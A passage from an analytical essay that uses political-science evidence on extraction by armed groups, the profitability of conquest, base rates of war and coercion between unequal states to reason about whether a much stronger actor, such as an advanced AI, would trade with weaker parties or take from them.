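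The villagers are better off with this ruler than with a raider who takes everything, but they would be better off still with neither. Olson's argument therefore explains why a strong actor might keep weaker ones alive and productive, but it doesn't imply that they would get a fair share.

Researchers can observe this choice in eastern Congo, where the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s and many armed groups live off the local population. For *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) collected yearly histories of 239 villages and 411 mines, covering 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewed households in private and trained local people to reconstruct events from memory.

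The study relies on coltan being harder to hide than gold. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner can produce up to 50 kilograms a day, which nobody can hide on the road to an airstrip. A gold miner typically produces between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day, which is easy to conceal. In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors were looking for a safe asset. Congolese armed groups caused neither rise, so Sánchez de la Sierra could compare how places with and without each mineral changed as that mineral's price rose.

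The first effect was violence. In 2000 the share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 for gold municipalities. But armed groups also settled at the coltan mines, where they set up customs posts and protected the miners. When the US price of coltan doubled, an index of taxation, control and protection at those mines rose by 0.16 standard deviations. This increase was concentrated near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out.

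Gold led to a different kind of rule because miners could hide it from armed groups that wanted to tax it. The groups settled in the villages where miners spent their money. They sold permits to work in the mines and taxed the food markets, and some created an administration to collect the money. A doubling of the gold price raised an index of how far armed groups controlled and protected these villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

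Whether villagers benefited depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. It was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units, which also ran illegal protection rackets. There was no clear gain under groups tied to foreign interests. Armed groups may have chosen villages that were getting richer anyway, so Sánchez de la Sierra also used a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups leave. Militia rule raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations in that analysis, and rule by the main foreign-linked group still had no clear effect. The method assumes that the agreement affected those villages differently only because the armed groups left, which is hard to check.

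Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to the groups' goals, since militias and the army were supposed to serve the population. But regional militias account for most of the militias' benefit, and households called them legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 17% for the foreign-linked groups. So it is still uncertain why some armed rulers helped. The study is good evidence for Olson's claim that bandits settle where they can collect taxes, but weaker evidence that self-interest is enough to make them benefit the people they tax.

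Settled rulers can also go back to looting. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, finds that when the Congolese state used a military operation to stop rebels from collecting taxes, the rebels turned to plundering the people they had been taxing. Plunder did not rise in this way when the state negotiated with rebels instead. This fits the harvest example, in which a ruler gains from restraint only if he expects to collect again.

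### Does conquering a modern economy pay?

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) argues that conquering an industrial country can still pay, whereas many scholars have thought that nationalist resistance would cost the occupier more than it could extract. Its cases include Germany's occupations of its western neighbours in both world wars, the French-led occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

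Liberman concludes that ruthless occupiers can profit from occupying industrial societies. Modern societies have more to take, and a sufficiently brutal occupier can suppress resistance and force people to cooperate. For example, it can make city dwellers who can't grow their own food work or starve. Liberman finds that occupiers profited little in two cases, Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, because they were not ruthless enough.

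Occupied France shows how much an occupier can extract. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) estimates that France's payments to Germany were as costly as a 16% cut in French consumption for twenty years. Forced labour and price controls added substantially to the burden. According to research described in Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, France paid much more, and much faster, than Germany did in reparations after the First World War. Those reparations, paid between 1923 and 1931, came to 83% of one year's German output. Germany left a French government in place at Vichy to raise the money. Armed groups in Congo similarly ruled through local chiefs in about 45% of cases.

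Liberman deliberately leaves the cost of winning the territory and the response of other states out of these figures, and accepts that conquest usually brings no net gain once they are included. Germany, for example, extracted a great deal from France but lost the war. In terms of the comparison at the start, Liberman asks how large V(1 − k) is after the costs of occupation, and sets aside q, F and L.

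Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, also doubts that Liberman's cases are typical. The sample includes only countries that an invader defeated and controlled well enough to try to extract something. Countries that fight hard against invasion are less likely to be included, and would probably also have been harder to exploit. Germany extracted payments from France, which fell quickly in 1940, but nobody knows what it could have extracted from Britain, which did not fall.

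The Soviet empire is Liberman's only case from after 1945 and his weakest evidence that conquest pays. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany just after the war but very little from its other satellites, and later it spent money to keep them. Brooks cites a RAND estimate that the empire cost as much as 3% of Soviet output in 1980, with about two thirds of the spending in Eastern Europe. He also cites a 1988 Soviet report that put subsidies to East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman replies that those countries' own military spending was worth more than the subsidies, but Brooks doubts that their armies would have been loyal or effective in a war.

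Brooks then argues that changes in production have made the richest countries less worth conquering, even if nobody resists. When one country made a whole car, a conqueror could take over the whole industry. Now the engine may come from one country and the transmission from another, so whoever conquers the second gets only a transmission factory, and its customers can switch to other suppliers. Alliances between firms spread technology across borders in the same way. Foreign investment has also become easier, which gives states another way to get what they might once have conquered.

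Wealth that depends on knowledge is also hard for a conqueror to take or exploit. A conqueror can carry off machinery, and the Soviet Union took many German scientists after the Second World War, but moving a whole skilled workforce is impractical. A supervisor can see whether a labourer is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or avoiding it. Close supervision also tends to reduce innovation, and investors hesitate to fund new ideas when a conqueror could confiscate the proceeds. Some wealth can be moved before a conqueror reaches it. When Iraqi forces searched bank computers in Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the money had already been transferred abroad electronically.

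Liberman's best counterargument is that advanced technology may make control easier, because cameras, microphones and databases help an occupier find and punish resistance. Brooks grants that skilled workers might not rebel, and argues instead that they are hard to supervise and finance. Both arguments could be right if modern economies have become easier to police but less rewarding to own. Brooks mostly reasons about incentives rather than testing the argument, and limits the conclusion to the most advanced countries.

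*Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) supports the idea that the source of a country's wealth matters. It links the decline of conquest for profit to the rise of states that earn their income from production. States that depend on income from land keep stronger economic motives to conquer. The paper looks at the attacker's economy, while Liberman and Brooks focus on the target's. A productive state gives up more by moving workers and capital into an army, although it may also need fewer of them to win.

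### Wealth that is easy to take

Taking pays best when the attacker can see the wealth and carry it away but the owner can't hide or move it first. Coltan near an airstrip is a good example. Gold is far easier to carry, but that also makes it easier for the miner to hide. Bank deposits are so easy to move that the owner may transfer them before soldiers arrive.

The attacker also does better if it doesn't need the owner's skill or consent afterwards. In the opening example, seizing destroyed a fifth of the value. If most of the value depended on what the owner knows, so that seizing destroyed three fifths, an attack would bring only 36 even with F and L both zero, compared with 60 from buying at 40.

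Being able to attack with little loss matters most when the wealth would survive a seizure. Suppose the strong side loses nothing from using force or from lost trade. If seizure would destroy only a fifth of the wealth, the strong side would pay at most 28, less than the 40 the owner would need to sell freely. If seizure would destroy three fifths, it would pay up to 64, so a voluntary sale is still possible. A common reason for expecting advanced AI to trade with people is comparative advantage, the principle that even a much more productive party can gain from trade. But this principle only shows that trade can be better than having no dealings, and a party that can attack with little loss will also compare trade with taking.

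## How often do disputes turn into war?

A strong actor may buy something or leave it alone even when it would gain by taking it. Published figures on how often states fight range from about one case in 300 to three in four. Much of the gap arises because researchers differ on which cases could have led to war.

### All pairs of states, or only those that could fight

Counting every pair of states gives the lowest rate of war between states. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of states since the Second World War. The two states were at war in 1,042 of these, or 0.34%.

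This figure differs from the chance that a pair will start a war in a given year, because two states that fight for eight years contribute eight dyad-years of war, and a war between one state and an alliance of ten can contribute ten pairs. Splitting alliances into pairs also causes errors. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, found that the usual computer methods list the United States and Finland as having fought each other in the Second World War because they were on opposite sides. For their own dataset, they checked whether one member of each pair had taken military action against the other.

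A bigger problem is that most of the peaceful pairs were like Indonesia and Bolivia, which had nothing to fight about. King and Zeng show that researchers can leave out nearly all the peaceful dyad-years and lose little information, as long as they correct for the omission afterwards. Suppose a researcher keeps all 1,042 dyad-years of war and a random 1% (3,028) of the peaceful ones. War then makes up 26% of the sample, but counting each peaceful dyad-year a hundred times brings the rate back to 0.34%. Someone who reads about famous wars and a few famous near misses has a similar sample but can't make that correction.

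Researchers can get a more useful rate by dropping pairs of states that couldn't plausibly fight. Which pairs they drop affects the rate even when there are few states. *Is War Disappearing?*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses data with 23 states and one new confrontation in 1816. It counts each pair twice because either state could start a confrontation. The one confrontation is then 0.2% of all possible ones, but 0.8% of those between neighbours. Counting only neighbours excludes too many pairs, though. The United States would have only Canada, Mexico and Russia (which is close to Alaska) as possible opponents today.

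The usual compromise is to keep neighbours and any pair that includes a major power. *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986* (Maoz and Russett, 1993) does this and keeps 36,162 dyad-years, about 12% of the total. In 714 of them (2.0%), the pair had a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The International Crisis Behavior data, which use a stricter definition, show a crisis in 448 (1.2%). The paper also gives counts of 959 and 359, so a range of 1% to 3% per year is a safer estimate.

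Pairs of neighbours and pairs that included a major power made up 12% of dyad-years but had 74% of all militarized disputes, so they were about twenty times as likely as other pairs to have a dispute in a given year. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) compared seven conditions across all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that being neighbours mattered most for the outbreak of war. If neighbours and major-power pairs also accounted for three quarters of the wars, their yearly rate of war would be about 2%, six times the rate for all pairs. Maoz and Russett also found fewer disputes between very unequal states, perhaps only because the weaker side gave way.

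Most militarized disputes stop well short of war. According to *Uncertainty*, another online textbook chapter, nearly a quarter of new disputes became wars in the worst decade since 1816, and in many decades the share was much smaller. Few disputes lasted as long as a year, and the most common number of battle deaths was zero.

### After a crisis begins

A crisis is more serious than most militarized disputes, because leaders already see a real chance of fighting. Rao reports that since 1945 roughly a quarter of crises have involved no violence, about a third minor clashes and another quarter serious clashes. The remaining 17% became full-scale wars. That is fifty times the 0.34% for all pairs, although the 17% is per crisis and the 0.34% is per year.

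Crises that began with a violent act led to serious clashes or war 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation, and 23% for those that began with a verbal, political or economic act. Part of this difference arises because a crisis that opens with an attack is already partway to a serious clash. More surprisingly, moving troops was no more dangerous than making threats or imposing economic penalties. Mobilising may help to avoid a fight by showing that a state isn't bluffing, or leaders may mobilise mainly when they expect the other side to back down.

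When leaders saw the threat as existential, 69% of crises reached serious clashes or war, compared with 37% of crises with lower stakes. About 42% of all crises reached that level, so if these figures all describe the same crises, leaders saw an existential threat in around one in six. People who worry about a conflict between humanity and advanced AI usually have existential stakes in mind, so 69% would be a closer starting point for them than 42%, if crises between states are a fair comparison.

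Even among these most dangerous crises, nearly a third ended with minor clashes or no fighting, though some of those may have been settled by coercion, as the one over Memel was in 1939.

### Ethnic groups in Africa

In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), James Fearon and David Laitin compared how often groups within African states turned to violence between 1960 and 1979 with how often they could have. They counted 20 cases of ethnic violence out of 38,383 possible ones (0.05%), and 52 cases of civil war out of 18,757 (0.28%).

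Fearon and Laitin had to estimate the number of possible conflicts, 38,383, because nobody can observe them all. The estimate grows with the number of years and the number of ethnic groups a researcher recognises in each country. Suppose a country had one civil war in 20 years, and any of its groups could have started one in any year. If a researcher counts 20 groups, the country had 400 possible civil wars and a rate of 0.25%. If the researcher merges related groups until only three remain, the same country had 60 possible civil wars and a rate of 1.7%.

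With a cruder count of groups, Fearon and Laitin's rates rise roughly eightfold, to 0.39% for ethnic violence and 2.3% for civil war. Counting every pair of groups in a country would instead have lowered the rate of ethnic violence. A country with 20 groups has 190 pairs, but Fearon and Laitin counted only about twice as many possible cases of ethnic violence as possible civil wars. The extra pairs would have included a great many that lived far apart and had little to do with each other.

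Violence was rare by either count. Fearon and Laitin explain this partly by noting that groups often punish their own members for harming outsiders, so a single crime doesn't start a feud. This works only if the group can find and discipline the offender, and if the other group trusts it to do so.

### Rising and ruling powers

The highest rate comes from a short list of dangerous rivalries. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 occasions in the past 500 years when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four exceptions were Spain's challenge to Portugal in the late 15th century, America's rise past Britain in the early 20th, the Cold War, and Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s.

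This class fits the theory of preventive war best because every case involves a power shift. But critics have objected, with some reason, to how Allison chose the cases. The boundaries between cases are often unclear. Britain did not go to war to stop Prussia from creating a powerful German Empire in 1871, but it fought that empire in 1914. Allison counts 1914 as a war between Britain and a rising Germany, and someone else could count 1871 as a peaceful transition. Other cases hardly look like transitions. Japan was not about to overtake the United States when it attacked in 1941, because its economy was a fraction of the size of America's.

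Historians are also more likely to notice a rising power when its rise leads to a bitter rivalry, so quiet transitions are easy to miss. If Allison had overlooked eight of them, the rate of war would be 50% instead of 75%.

Sixteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, even if nobody disputed the list. If they were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 93%. The rate may also have changed over time, since the only two cases that began after 1945 were peaceful.

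| Cases counted | Length of each case | Outcome | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of states since 1945 | One year | At war | 0.34% | King and Zeng |
| Neighbours and pairs with a major power, 1946–86 | One year | Militarized dispute | 2.0% | Maoz and Russett |
| Neighbours and pairs with a major power, 1946–86 | One year | Crisis | 1.2% | Maoz and Russett |
| Possible ethnic violence in Africa, 1960–79 | One year | Ethnic violence | 0.05%, or 0.39% with a cruder count | Fearon and Laitin |
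| Possible civil wars in Africa, 1960–79 | One year | Civil war | 0.28%, or 2.3% with a cruder count | Fearon and Laitin |
| Militarized disputes since 1816 | One dispute | War | Nearly 25% in the worst decade, much less in many | *Uncertainty* |
| Crises since 1945 | One crisis | Full-scale war | 17% | Rao |
| Crises over an existential threat since 1945 | One crisis | Serious clashes or war | 69% | Rao |
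| Rising and ruling powers, past 500 years | Often decades | War | 75% | Allison |

### How small yearly risks add up

Some of these rates are far apart partly because they cover different lengths of time. Suppose that war has a probability r each year, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of n peaceful years in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one war is

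1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At 1% a year, this comes to about 10% over a decade, 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century.

If a power transition takes 50 years, Allison's 75% chance of war is the same as a risk of 2.7% a year. By the same formula, if each crisis has a 17% chance of becoming a war, two rivals that go through five crises have a 61% chance of fighting at least one war.

The formula can mislead when the risk varies a lot between pairs. Maoz and colleagues note that over 90% of pairs of states have never had a militarized dispute, while a tiny minority account for most disputes. Take 100 pairs with an average yearly risk of war of 1%. If they all run the same risk, about 40 will have fought at least once after 50 years. If five pairs run a risk of 20% each and the other 95 run none, the average is still 1%, but only those five will have fought, most of them many times. In that case, the average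 is a bad forecast for every pair.

Over long periods, the chance of war also depends heavily on whether the yearly risk is falling. A constant risk of 2% a year makes war almost certain within 300 years. If the risk starts at 2% and halves every 20 years, there is a 45% chance that war never happens. So a low yearly rate of conflict is little evidence that peace will last indefinitely, as people would want it to with advanced AI, unless there is some reason to expect the risk to keep falling.

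### Is the long peace luck?

Great powers have not fought a war against each other since 1945, or since 1953 if China counted as a great power when it fought the United States in Korea. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought this could easily be luck, though many people conclude from it that major war is dying out. Over the past few centuries, great powers fought about two wars against each other per century, which suggests a risk of about 2% a year. If that risk never changed, the chance of no such war in the 77 years after 1945 was 0.98⁷⁷, or 21%, and the chance of none from 1953 to 2026 was 23%.

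Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) is largely a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argues that violence of many kinds, including war, has declined over the centuries. Pinker credits the Enlightenment and the modern state with much of the decline. Braumoeller answers that states reduce violence within their borders but can also mobilise for war on a scale that smaller societies could not.

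Braumoeller also objected to Pinker's statistics. *Is War Disappearing?* explains that the number of conflicts has to be divided by the number of opportunities to fight, and that some ups and downs are just chance. The chapter repeats the test with newer data up to 2014, dividing the number of new confrontations by the number of pairs of countries that are neighbours or include a major power. The rate was unusually low in the decades after Napoleon and rose sharply around the world wars. Otherwise it has kept returning to a little under 0.75% a year, or about 1.5% if each pair is counted only once, though it was slightly higher during the Cold War.

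The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that Braumoeller found states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War. But Braumoeller's book reports no long-term decline in how often wars happen or how deadly they are. Its data come from the Correlates of War Project and cover conflicts between recognised states, so they leave out most colonial conquests.

Braumoeller worried more about how large the next war might be than about the number of wars. Most wars are small, but a few are enormous, and the two kinds look alike at the start. Leaders who are losing often escalate, and each step can seem reasonable when they take it. Braumoeller estimated that if the next century has 50 wars, there is a 13% chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. By the formula above, that figure implies a risk of less than 0.3% per war.

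People who think the decline is real can reply that confrontations are the wrong thing to count. The strongest states may have become less willing to fight one another, but wars between them are so rare that the change would barely show up in a count of all confrontations. There is good reason to expect such a change, because nuclear weapons make war far more destructive for states that have them, which in the bargaining model widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting. In Altman's records of conquest, states also try to take much less land at a time than they did before 1945.

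Democracy is a weaker explanation for this peace because it can't explain why the United States never fought the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy. Maoz and Russett did find no wars between democracies from 1946 to 1986, and the pattern held when they allowed for wealth, growth, alliances and distance.

More years of peace will not settle the argument soon. If the risk of a major war were a constant 2% a year, the peace would have to last 149 years, until the 2090s, before its probability fell below 5%, the level at which researchers usually reject a statistical hypothesis. But the peace so far is some evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 2% or 0.5%. The chance of 77 years of peace was 21% at the higher risk and 68% at the lower one, so after those years the lower risk is about three times as likely as the higher one.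 This person should still put the chance of a major war in the following 77 years at 43%.

### The latest counts

Braumoeller and Pinker wrote before the recent rise in fighting between states. The latest release of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) records 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since the data begin in 1946. Thirteen of them each caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths that year, the most conflicts of that size since 1992. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record.

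*Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses the same data and finds the 65 conflicts in 35 countries. It reports more than 255,000 deaths from organised violence, while Uppsala University reports about 244,600. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is more cautious about conflicts between states. Its *Global trends in armed conflict* counts six in 2025, up from three the year before.

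A record number of conflicts isn't necessarily a record rate. From 1946 to 1986 the world had about 110 states on average, which form 5,995 pairs, about a third of today's number. Eight conflicts today are therefore the same share of all pairs as two or three would have been then. But many of the additional pairs have no reason to fight, so this comparison understates how serious the recent rise is.

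The new figures are evidence against the view that war between states is disappearing. They are weaker evidence about wars between great powers, because the United States, China and Russia did not fight one another in 2025. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, did fight, but they stopped within days.

The number of wars is also a poor guide to the number of people killed. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62% of the world's battle-related deaths in 2025. Attacks on civilians, which a count of wars leaves out, killed another 76,500 people that year, up from 14,200 in 2024. Massacres in Sudan caused most of the increase.

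## Are weaker states attacked more often than equal ones?

Of the crises since 1945, 17% became full-scale wars. That figure covers both disputes between equals and disputes between powerful states and their small neighbours. An advanced AI might be much stronger than anyone it faced, so it matters whether strong states attack weak ones more often than they attack each other.

According to balance-of-power theory, states of similar strength deter one another, and a state that nobody can check will impose its will on the rest. According to a rival theory, clear superiority makes fighting unnecessary because both sides know who would win, so the weaker one gives way. On this view, the risk of war rises when a challenger catches up.

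In the bargaining model, strength changes what each side gets but not the chance of war, unless the sides misjudge that strength. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If two sides look equal but one is secretly 50% stronger than it looks, its chance of winning is 60% instead of 50%. If it already looks nine times as strong as its opponent, the same hidden strength raises its chance only from 90% to 93%. Very unequal sides therefore have less room to disagree about their chances of winning, which favours the second theory.

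### Who fights, and who starts it

Most statistical studies also favour the second theory. Bremer found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, though this ranked only fifth among six conditions that affected the risk. Oneal and Russett, in *The Kantian Peace*, found fewer militarized disputes between unequal states from 1885 to 1992.

*The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, tests the two theories on data from 1816 to 2014. It measures a state's power by its share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. Unequal pairs of states had fewer confrontations, as the second theory predicts. But the stronger state was more likely to have started them, which fits the first theory, and the author admits not knowing why.

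Both results can be true. Suppose two equal states each have a 1% chance of attacking the other in a given year, or about 2% for the pair. If one were much stronger, its chance of attacking might be 1.1% and the weaker state's 0.7%, or about 1.8% for the pair. The unequal pair would fight less often, but the weaker state's risk of being attacked would be 1.1% instead of the 1% it would face from an equal.

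The chapter's estimates imply that these effects are small. When one state is ten times as strong as another, it is about 1.5 times as likely as the weaker one to start a confrontation between them. It is about a fifth more likely to start one than if the two were equal, which would raise a yearly risk of 0.75% to 0.9%. Being neighbours raises the risk far more than this difference in strength does.

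Comparing equal pairs of countries with unequal ones also hides the effect of size. Large, powerful countries have more ability and more reason to fight, and Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that most studies don't properly account for this. When one country gains power and the other doesn't, the pair becomes more unequal, which lowers the risk of conflict, but one of the countries is also more powerful than before, which raises it. Hegre finds that the second effect is larger, so the risk goes up. The arrival of a new and very powerful actor looks more like one country gaining power than like a comparison of existing pairs.

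Near-equals also spend most of their time at peace. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists only ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides. Counting each pair of major powers separately, it finds 2,660 years of peace up to 2000. Britain and France did not go to war with each other between 1816 and 1940, despite two arms races and a British fear of invasion that led the government to build fortresses along the coast. The fortresses and fleets may have kept that peace by maintaining a balance of power, but nobody can observe what the two countries would have done without them.

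The political scientist Douglas Gibler doubts that equality causes much of the fighting between equals. The relative strength of two states rarely changes, so most pairs that are equal now have been roughly equal since they became states. When an empire collapses, the neighbouring states that emerge tend to be similarly strong and to have unsettled borders. Many become lasting rivals, and rivalry explains much of the extra conflict that other researchers attribute to equality. In Gibler's analysis, the link between equality and conflict disappears once he controls for the conditions under which the states were founded.

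The years after the First World War fit this account. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) records 25 military threats between 1920 and 1924, twice the average for a five-year period. Many came from Eastern European states with competing claims to land that Austria-Hungary had lost, though others concerned German reparations. If Gibler is right, it is more useful to ask whether two parties have something to fight over than whether they are equally strong.

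### What the peace of unequal pairs contains

A low rate of war between unequal states partly reflects weaker states surrendering without a fight. In the autumn of 1939, for example, the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three agreed under threat, and the Soviet Union occupied and annexed them in the summer of 1940. The pairs made up of the Soviet Union and each Baltic state contribute 60 dyad-years without a war from 1921 to 1940. They then contribute nothing until 1991, because states that no longer exist drop out of the data.

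Sechser's data cover 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Minor powers were the targets of 85% of the threats, counting each challenger separately. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%.

Threats from stronger states succeeded less often than threats from weaker ones. Challengers that spent more than the target on their military succeeded 36% of the time, and the rest succeeded 60% of the time. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases (18%) when they threatened states without them. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) reports a higher success rate, 30%, for nuclear threats meant to force a change.

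Such findings need not mean that military weakness is a key asset in coercion, though they would if taken at face value, according to an objection on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Strong and weak states may make different demands. For example, a strong state that demands something worth 50 and succeeds 36% of the time would gain 18 on average, while a weaker state that demands something worth 20 and succeeds 60% of the time would gain 12. Strong challengers also made far more threats, so they account for 59 of the 87 successes, or about seven per decade.

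Some challengers whose threats failed then got what they wanted by force. Sechser counts the 1990 American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait as a failed threat because Iraq rejected it, but an American-led coalition then drove the Iraqi army out.

Sechser excludes implicit demands, so the data omit states that gave way at a hint, which may have been the easiest victims. Robert Lansing's hint to Denmark about its islands probably would not have counted, even if it had come after 1918. The data also exclude cases in which a state seized something before demanding it. The 59 successes are therefore a minimum count of the times better-armed states got what they wanted by threatening weaker ones.

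### Why weak states refuse

Many weak states defied opponents that could probably have beaten them, which is still puzzling. One explanation is that a powerful state can make threats and small deployments so easily that they reveal little about how long it would fight. Threats accompanied by troop movements or other shows of force succeeded half the time, compared with one in eight of the others, so signals do seem to matter. But states may make a show of force mainly when they care most about the outcome, which could explain some of the difference.

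Another explanation, from *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), is that giving in can damage a state's reputation and invite more demands. Suppose a strong state demands land that its neighbour values at 10, and the neighbour would lose 15 in a war. The neighbour should hand over the land if no more demands would follow. But if it sees a 60% chance of a second demand just as large, giving in means an expected loss of 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16, so it does better to fight.

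A challenger that understood this could still avoid war by asking for slightly less or by offering compensation worth a little more than 1. Sechser argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate how much their targets fear for their reputation, and so offer too little. If the challenger in the example thought its neighbour saw only a 20% chance of another demand, it would estimate the neighbour's loss from giving in at 12. It would offer no compensation and be surprised when the neighbour fought.

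*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that powerful states need a reputation for restraint to make their threats work. A threat works only if the target believes that refusing will bring an attack and that complying will prevent one. Greater power makes a state's threat to attack more believable but its promise to hold back less so. This is the commitment problem again, caused by a lasting difference in power instead of a shift. The evidence comes from a survey in which American citizens responded to an imaginary dispute with China, so it is better evidence of how people reason than of what governments do.

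Finland refused Stalin's demands in the same months that the Baltic states accepted theirs, and the Soviet Union invaded, hoping to install a puppet government. The Finnish army held out for more than three months. In the peace, Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had first demanded, but it stayed independent, unlike the three Baltic states. Four countries are too few to prove that resistance was wiser, but the Finns were right to worry about further demands.

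Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that one-sided concessions made only to avoid war are sometimes a rational way to survive. For example, a state with several enemies may need to save its strength for the most dangerous one.

### How unequal wars end

When weak states fight stronger ones, they win more often than their size would suggest. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) examines conflicts since 1800 in which one side had far more people and soldiers than the other. The stronger side won about 70% of them, but its success rate fell over time, and the weaker side won slightly more than half of those fought after 1950.

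Arreguín-Toft attributes this to how the two sides fight. When both fought the same way, such as army against army, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they fought differently, for example when guerrillas avoided battle with a conventional army, the weaker side won 63% of the time.

These odds affect whether a strong side gains more by seizing something or by buying it. In the earlier example, a strong side with a 90% chance of winning could expect to gain 72 by seizing, before subtracting the cost of force, and 60 by buying. With a 70% chance, the expected gain from seizing falls to 56, so buying is better even if force costs nothing.

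The stronger side's advantage is probably larger than 70% suggests, because the figure leaves out states that gave in without fighting, as the Baltic states did. Many of the later conflicts were also insurgencies, which the stronger side could lose by withdrawing. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 with its own territory untouched, after a war that killed far more Vietnamese than Americans. A weaker side can win this way only if the stronger one has somewhere to withdraw to and eventually decides that the fight isn't worth it.

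### States that disappeared

In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counts 207 states between 1816 and 2000 and finds that 66 of them died, meaning that they lost control of their foreign policy to another state. About three quarters of those deaths were violent. Others were voluntary, as when states merged.

A weak state's danger depends on rivalry between its neighbours as well as on its own weakness. States between two rivals were especially likely to lose their independence, because each rival might have been content to leave the state alone but could not trust the other to do the same. Poland, for example, lost its independence in 1939 after Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide it.

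Violent state death has become very rare since 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, a US-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Many scholars attribute this decline to a norm against conquest, the shared expectation that states will not take one another's territory by force or recognise the gains of any that do. Nuclear weapons, American alliances and the lower value of conquered land may also have contributed. Because these developed over the same decades as the norm, its separate effect is difficult to measure.

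### Taking a little at a time

The norm has done less to stop small seizures. According to PoliSciData's summary of his study, Altman counted 112 sudden, successful seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat of force led a state to hand over territory.

This need not conflict with Sechser's data, in which 41% of threats succeeded and 59% involved territory. Sechser counts a demand that an opponent withdraw its troops from a disputed area as territorial, and meeting such a demand need not transfer any land. Both datasets suggest that a count of negotiated settlements misses much of what strong states take.

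States that seize land now tend to choose places with few people and no garrison, where the owner is less likely to start a war over the loss. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an uninhabited islet in the Aegean, and each warned the other to drop its claim. Altman infers that fear of war restrains states more than respect for borders does. If respect for borders were the main restraint, seizures of small, undefended places should have declined along with larger seizures, but they have not.

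### Is the norm against conquest weakening?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a war of conquest by any definition. Sechser points out in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* that the invasion, like the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939, followed a failed campaign of threats, and that in both wars the weaker side resisted far more effectively than outsiders expected. Russia declared four Ukrainian regions part of its territory in September 2022, and at the start of 2026 it held about a fifth of the country.

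In October 2022, the United Nations General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to condemn Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory, which showed strong support, at least in words, for the norm against conquest. In February 2025, a resolution that again called on Russia to withdraw passed with only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia. The two texts differed, and some governments may have wanted to leave room for peace talks, but the loss of American support matters because the norm has depended heavily on American power. Fazal had warned in 2022 that the norm could weaken if Russia succeeded in Ukraine.

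Other recent cases, such as Azerbaijan's attack on Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023, are harder to classify. Ethnic Armenians had governed the region for three decades, but other governments recognised it as part of Azerbaijan, so the attack was not a conquest of another state's land. It was still a clear case of a much stronger side getting by force what it had not obtained by negotiation. The defenders surrendered within a day, and more than 100,000 people, nearly the whole Armenian population, then fled.

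In December 2024, Israel seized territory in southern Syria almost without a fight. When the Syrian government collapsed, its soldiers left their posts, and Israeli troops occupied a demilitarised zone and the summit of Mount Hermon. Israel called the move temporary, but its troops were still there a year later.

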